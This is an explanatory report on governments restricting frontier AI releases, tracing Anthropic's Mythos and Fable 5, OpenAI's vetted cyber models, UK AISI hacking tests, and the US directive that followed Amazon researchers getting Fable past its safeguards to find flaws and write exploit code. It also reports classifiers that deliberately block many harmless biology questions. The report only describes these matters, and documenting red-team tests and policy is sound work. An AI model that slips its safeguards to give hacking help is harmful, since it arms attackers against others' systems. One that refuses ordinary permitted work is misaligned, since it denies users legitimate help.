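# Will governments restrict the release of frontier AI to the public?

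## What would it mean to stop treating frontier AI as a consumer product?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, summarise documents, tutor a student and look for flaws in other programs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank.

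Since OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in 2022, frontier AI companies have mostly sold their best models like other software, to anyone who signs up. In 2026, some developers began offering certain models only to users they had vetted. The US government had one public model withdrawn and asked OpenAI to release another in stages. Whether these steps amount to a new way of treating AI depends on what counts as a restriction, which depends on how a model reaches its users.

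### How the public gets a model

Developers build a model in two main steps. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI. The finished weights are a set of numbers that anyone who has them can copy.

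GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Most people use models through apps like this. Businesses more often use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers. Some developers also release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights for download.

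When people use a model through an app or an API, its weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, send a fix to every user at once, or switch the model off. Downloaded weights are on the user's own machine, outside the developer's control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, however, that determined users can still find copies elsewhere. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model from the public therefore has to act before the weights are published, because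 downloaded copies can't be withdrawn.

Any rule must also define which models it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that no research links that number to danger. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of this type improve when they get more time to think about a question, and a count of training operations doesn't capture this improvement. They would prefer rules for companies that spend more than a set amount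 on AI research.

The US government chose another method in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. This method tracks the danger more closely than counting operations does, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

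### Degrees of restriction

Governments and developers have seven main ways to limit a release. From the mildest to the most severe, they are:

1. Published safety plans. SB 53 obliges large developers to post a "frontier AI framework" on their websites, in the California Legislature's words "clearly and conspicuously".
2. Notice to government. The same law makes those developers report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) points out.
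3. Pre-release review, in which a government body tests a model before the public can use it. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before they share it with other partners.
4. Staged release to successively wider groups. OpenAI began this way with GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026.
5. Vetted access, for approved users only. On the same day Anthropic said it had clearance to offer its cybersecurity model Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, according to the analysis firm Stratfor.
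6. A release licence, meaning that the law requires approval first. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank, says that China's government holds a veto over the AI products its citizens can use.
7. Prohibition. The nearest example is the US directive of 12 June 2026 that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, after which Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

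Safety plans and notices don't directly change which model the public gets or when. A review may delay release by some weeks. Staged release always delays access for at least the people in the later stages, while vetted access denies most people the model for as long as the policy lasts. A licence requirement moves the final decision on release from the developer to the government, even if the government approves every application.

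In practice the degrees overlap. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch, offered it first to a small group of partners whose names the government had, and later opened it to everyone. It also matters who imposes the restriction, which may not be obvious from outside. Developers sometimes choose to stage a release because a small first group can find malfunctions before millions of people run into them. But OpenAI wrote that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

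### Consumer protection and security control

Consumer protection rules are meant to protect the buyer, and they treat AI as a product even when they shut out a whole group of customers. For example, an age limit on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, keeps children away from a product that may hurt them. Liability for defects lets an injured customer sue the maker. Some US states have taken up bills on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment, alongside the bills on frontier models that ZwillGen describes.

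Security controls are meant to protect people other than the customer. A model can work perfectly and delight a customer who is using it to break into a hospital's network. Governments call a technology with both civilian and harmful uses "dual-use", and they have treated encryption software and dangerous pathogens this way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites the US Federal Select Agent Program as a model. Most people who possess certain germs or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, assess security risks and accept inspections. The authorities ask who the holder is and what the holder might do, which a consumer regulator seldom needs to know.

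The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026), an opinion piece on the June directive, overstates the change when it concludes that Washington has in effect put frontier models in the same category as weapons. It contrasts software companies, which can normally sell to any willing buyer, with makers of fighter jets, which cannot. But by 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch of GPT-5.6, the administration had cleared the model for broad release, so its developer could sell it to the public like other software.

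A licence can be a form of product regulation or security control, depending on the harm it is meant to prevent. Medicines are consumer goods, yet a company may sell one only after testing and official approval. The approval mainly protects the patient. A government that licensed AI models because they might give users bad medical advice would likewise be regulating a product. If it licensed them because some users might use them to attack a power grid, it would be exercising security control, even if the forms and waiting time were the same.

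### Does AI fit the product category at all?

Anton Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, accepts that today's AI systems are products but thinks product law suits them badly, partly because they are so general. The general knowledge and skill at explaining that make a model a good tutor for a child also make it useful to a criminal. Regulators applying product rules look for harms and decide whether each is acceptable. Liability law also focuses on harms, so a company that has helped millions of people gets no credit for it when one injured person sues. Leicht expects every interest group to press for limits on the one harm it can see, while hardly anyone lobbies for the benefits that would be lost.

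Autonomy makes it harder to assign blame under product law, which holds users responsible for misuse and makers for defects. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, may do something that neither the user nor the maker intended or could have foreseen. Strict liability makes the maker pay however careful it has been, but it encourages safer design only where the maker can reduce the risk. Leicht, following Dean Ball, worries that it would just paralyse deployment where the maker can't. Some effects also come from many products together. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, as many believe, a review of any one handset or app would have missed the harm.

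Leicht would instead aim policy at the inputs, meaning the companies that build models and the control of data, computing power and the models themselves. Leicht acknowledges that this would mean tolerating some scams, crimes and job losses that narrower rules might have prevented.

The claim that good and bad capabilities are inseparable is too strong. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Leicht argues more convincingly that product rules do not cover models a company runs only internally, but a restriction on public release would not cover them either. The essay makes a case against using consumer law as the main tool for governing frontier AI, but it gives little support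 for holding models back from the public.

### The licensing proposal of 2023 and the voluntary years

The idea of treating frontier AI as a security matter predates the events of 2026. Anderljung and colleagues set out a plan for it in July 2023. The 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but they did not write on behalf of their employers.

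"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, bases its case for regulation on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, even after release. Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models also spread. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly fines or a licence.

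They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive. A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval. They also considered a licence to develop, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. One precedent was experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing. They acknowledged objections that still stand: rules could become fixed too early, burden small developers, entrench large ones and leave regulators dependent on the industry's expertise.

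The United States adopted little of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then in September 2025 signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not make developers ask for permission. Brookings, a research institute, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company promises into something the public can monitor and enforce.

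The approach remained largely voluntary until spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and in May Google, Microsoft and others agreed to give the federal government access to their models, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported. Executive Order 14409 still described the system as voluntary, and one clause says the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The directive against Anthropic followed ten days later. By the end of June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was calling the system a de facto preapproval regime, meaning that developers need approval in practice though no law requires it.

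### Four tests

*AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) observes that governments increasingly want a say in when frontier systems are released, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted. A government may achieve one of these aims without the others, so the question of whether governments will restrict frontier AI needs a separate answer for each.

A government delays a release if the public gets a model later than its developer planned because officials asked for or ordered the delay. Time spent on the developer's own testing does not count. The delay can be longer than the official review. Under the June order, the government's 30 days come before the partner phase, so Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, warns that the wait for public release may be longer than 30 days.

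A government can block a release only if it can keep a model off the market, or take it off, against the will of a company that is ready to fight. Requests are harder to judge. The Center for American Progress argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional. If that is right, a request would work as a veto. We would find out if a company refused a request and released its model anyway.

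The most direct test of whether frontier AI is still a consumer product is whether some capabilities are permanently withheld from the public, since a model released a month late is still sold to consumers. The test concerns capabilities more than whole models, because a company can sell a model to everyone and block certain uses for all but vetted customers. Permanence is hard to observe within a few months, but a reasonable sign would be a restriction with no end date that stays in place after rival models of equal strength arrive. If one of those rivals is open-weight, the public has the capability regardless of the policy.

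A restriction rests on law only if a statute or published regulation sets the criteria and developers can challenge decisions in court. In October 2026 the US framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not tell. Restrictions without a legal basis can be just as binding while they last, but the sitting president or a successor can drop or tighten them overnight.

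## Why did AI companies start keeping their strongest models from the public?

AI companies had held models back before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English, but published only a small version of it. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was far more capable, to the public.

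In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model because it could break into computers. This danger is easier to test for than the danger of a flood of fake news.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. Only members of a programme called Project Glasswing could use the model. They were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised members up to $100 million of free usage and promised open-source security groups $4 million in donations. In June the company added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

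Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Within weeks it had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

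Anthropic withheld Mythos mainly because finding and exploiting such flaws had until then taken rare expertise, and a public release would have let anyone do it. The company also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, so it wanted the defenders of important software to have a head start. On 22 May Anthropic added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It presented the restriction as temporary from the beginning, because it hoped to sell such models to everyone once it had those safeguards.

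### How much of the software got repaired

A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and some did. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

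Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as severe as the model had estimated. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

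Several months later, still only a small share of the flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixes five months into the project, or 0.8% of all findings. That percentage understates how often maintainers fixed flaws, because most of the findings had never reached them. Of the flaws that maintainers had received and nobody had withdrawn, about 9% were fixed. The equivalent figure in May was 6%, based on an Anthropic dashboard that listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, as quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security site.

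The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious, and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic answers that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and that by convention developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. This explains the low count in May but not the count after five months, although Anthropic probably misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. The head start seems to have worked well for companies that could fix their own code, and poorly for volunteers with a long queue of reports.

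### OpenAI's versions for vetted defenders

OpenAI's first counterpart to Mythos Preview was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 for vetted security specialists. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. The company then launched Daybreak, which combines its models with its coding agent Codex to find and repair flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the programme as more open than Anthropic's but "still carefully gated". Daybreak's lowest tier was the ordinary GPT-5.5, and above it was Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting scheme. The company later offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

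In August OpenAI split Daybreak's vetted access into two levels. Members of Daybreak Blue get GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without its usual filters. Members of Daybreak Red get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which they can use to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The public version of Sol, which has the filters, answered 1.5%, and the Blue version answered 2%. Since removing the filters made almost no difference, Sol's refusals must come mainly from its training.

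### One model in two versions

On 9 June, eighteen days after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards, Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model to the public. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and, in consultation with the US government, released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two versions have the same underlying model and price but different safeguards.

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting Fable's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and that Fable performed as well as Mythos in those. Anthropic lifts safeguards only for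 approved customers, and only in the field they are approved for. It lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5, and planned a separate programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

This arrangement has drawbacks for the public. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a biologist with an ordinary question will usually get the weaker model. The company also began storing all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

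Eighteen days is a short time to go from inadequate safeguards to adequate ones, but Anthropic said it had been improving them for months. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of staff on the problem in the month before launch. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable.

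The arrangement has continued. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, it opened three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### What the British tests measured

The best outside evidence on these models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", and lets a model try to take them over without human help.

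In April AISI tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that it also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. In May a newer version of Mythos took over a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

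These ranges were easy in important ways. They had no defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI acknowledged this and later built harder ones.

The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart, encrypts or signs its internal traffic and runs software that detects attacks on individual machines. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password. AISI told it to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research systems' administrator and gave it no further instructions.

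AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
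| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats about the results. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what the public could do with the models. The attack-detection software ran with no security team, human or AI, to respond to it. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. The most serious problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected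 servers without first breaking into the outer machines. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The tests are good evidence that these models can take over a hardened but unmonitored network once they have a connection to it, but weak evidence that they could do the same to a bank, whose security staff might notice fifteen hours of probing. Even so, only eight months earlier, the best model tested on AISI's earlier range, a weakly defended network, took it over in fewer than a third of its attempts.

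*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular classes as "Elite".

### The evidence on biology

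The evidence for withholding biological capabilities is thinner, and much of it comes from the developers. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work.

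Its main example concerns adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The correct answers came from unpublished Dyno Therapeutics data, so the models could not have seen them in training. Mythos-class models beat AI systems built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic pointed out that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

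That is far from making a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and the model only had to make predictions about a virus used in medicine, not produce anything in a laboratory. In a second experiment, which was closer to practical work, Mythos 5 chose binding sites on proteins, ran design software and recovered from its own errors without human help. It matched or beat skilled human operators in at least one case, and nine of the 14 proteins in the study yielded strong drug candidates. These experiments show growing skill at steps that drug designers and weapon makers might share, but they don't measure how much the model would help a malicious person make a working pathogen. We would need to know that to judge whether blocking most of biology is proportionate.

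### "Critical" models on general sale

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities, and the top rating for hacking is "Critical". A model gets this rating if it can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have this rating, and AISI said that its own results support it. OpenAI sells both models to the public, although in April Anthropic had considered a weaker model too dangerous to sell that way.

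The two decisions are fairly consistent, because the rating describes what a model can do with its safeguards off, while the decision to sell depends on what customers can get it to do with the safeguards on. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it released Fable 5. By the summer, both companies were selling their strongest models but blocking certain uses.

But this relies heavily on the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts meant to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve prompts therefore got past Astra's refusals, leaving OpenAI's monitoring to catch them. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. As models improve, each safeguard failure gives an attacker more capable help, so a refusal rate that was good enough for Sol may not be good enough for Astra.

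Attackers are already using AI, though mostly in unsophisticated ways. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often used cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said that they exploited only known weaknesses, so they do not appear to have used a "Critical" model to find zero-days. But the use of resellers means that a developer that judges risk by account may not know who is using the account.

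### Was it marketing, or a shortage of computing power?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that journalists had spread Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which he said was untrue.

Some of the evidence supports Schneier's view. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. On AISI's hardest set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed, as the research group Epoch AI noted in a review of the evidence.

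However, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found in April that the model was a step up over its predecessors, and AISI had no product to sell. The arrival of an equally capable model within weeks also fits Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that Mythos was harmless, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and kept the less restricted version for vetted users. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed with Anthropic on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic surely enjoyed the publicity, but that doesn't explain why it later gave paying customers a weaker model for most questions about biology.

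The other suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone and presented a shortage as caution. Capacity was tight. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much as Fable 5 per token, the unit of text developers charge by, so it may well have been expensive to run. Nobody outside the company can rule out that a shortage contributed to the decision in April.

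A shortage of computing power can't explain the arrangement since June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, and Fable needs extra computing for its classifiers. Keeping a customer on Fable therefore saves Anthropic little or nothing, except when a request falls back to the older model. When Anthropic needed to ration computing power, it imposed fees and usage limits and said that was the reason.

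## Why did the US government have Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, and why did it return?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. The US Commerce Department feared that foreign military intelligence services would exploit the model, so it barred all foreigners from using it. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the technique and promised closer cooperation on future models. Fable 5 was the first publicly available AI model to be suspended because of government intervention, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

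### From release to shutdown

Amazon is a partner in Project Glasswing and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on Thursday 11 June that the company's researchers had got Fable to give them information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Five other companies testing the release also found a workaround, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

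On Friday, officials called Anthropic and asked it to take Fable down. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow and had not defeated the safeguards as a whole. He did not persuade the officials, and President Trump approved an order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

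Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Amodei, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", "wherever located" (News Times, 2026). This included foreigners inside the United States, because US rules treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The letter relied on export control law, though experts doubted that this law covers models people use over the internet, as Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

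The directive did not bar Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

### What the government feared

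Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. His letter included no evidence for this, and Anthropic complained that it contained no details of the security concern. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

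An administration official gave a somewhat different reason in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This resembles Anthropic's argument in April for giving defenders a head start. The official's explanation suggests that some officials were worried about any public release of a model this capable, and that the Amazon report gave them a reason to act.

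The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official said the government imposed export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the privacy association IAPP. Another official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

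Most of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the story. But both accounts include a request to take the model down, and Anthropic took it down only after receiving the order that evening. The case is therefore the best available evidence of what happens when a developer refuses such a request.

Some people suspected the directive had another motive, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the directive. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. A person close to Anthropic also told Freifeld and Shepardson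 that officials had tested Fable beforehand and approved its deployment.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers got Fable to find software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, appeared to be the only outside expert who had read their paper. She considered the work defensive and called the directive "heavy-handed and hasty".

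Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable had found. Anthropic tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight could reproduce it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7. Because Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, a government could not recall it by giving its developer an order.

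These results make it unlikely that the outputs in Amazon's report would have helped an attacker who already had access to other models. Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence, but Moussouris independently reached a similar verdict, and outsiders can try the other models themselves. The tests are weaker evidence of what else the technique could do, because the flaws were simple and a weak model can match a strong one on easy problems. Officials maintained that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, it might also have found difficult flaws that no other model could. Anthropic denies that it exposed any ability unique to Mythos, and the press accounts of the officials' claim include no evidence for it. Two weeks after the directive, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, still described the workaround's severity as contested.

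Anthropic also objected to the standard it thought the government was applying. It said that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow way, so requiring a recall over one such bypass "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic is probably right about the safeguards, which no developer claims are perfect. But an administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level. By that reasoning, a narrow bypass justifies a recall only if the model is exceptionally capable.

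The narrower standard would have exempted most models in June, but it would cover more as rivals catch up. The government does not seem to have applied it consistently. OpenAI now sells GPT-6 Astra to the public, although some prompts get it to provide forbidden cyber help.

### Objections from security professionals and Congress

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the effort. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signers argued that other leading models also had the weakness Amazon had reported, and that withdrawing Fable hurt defenders more than attackers. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including Moussouris and Joe Levy, the head of the security company Sophos. By Monday, more than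 80 had signed.

The letter is weak evidence about the bypass, because almost none of the signers could have read Amazon's paper, but they had direct knowledge of the harm to defenders. The directive had also taken Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who already worked without the cyber safeguards, so bypassing Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new.

The first reactions in Congress were cautious. Angus King, an independent senator, called the action "pretty extreme" and said the administration's known dislike of Anthropic made him sceptical. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said it was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but warned against putting American companies and defenders at a disadvantage. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, complained that political appointees were making the decisions instead of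 experts, as CyberScoop reported in *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

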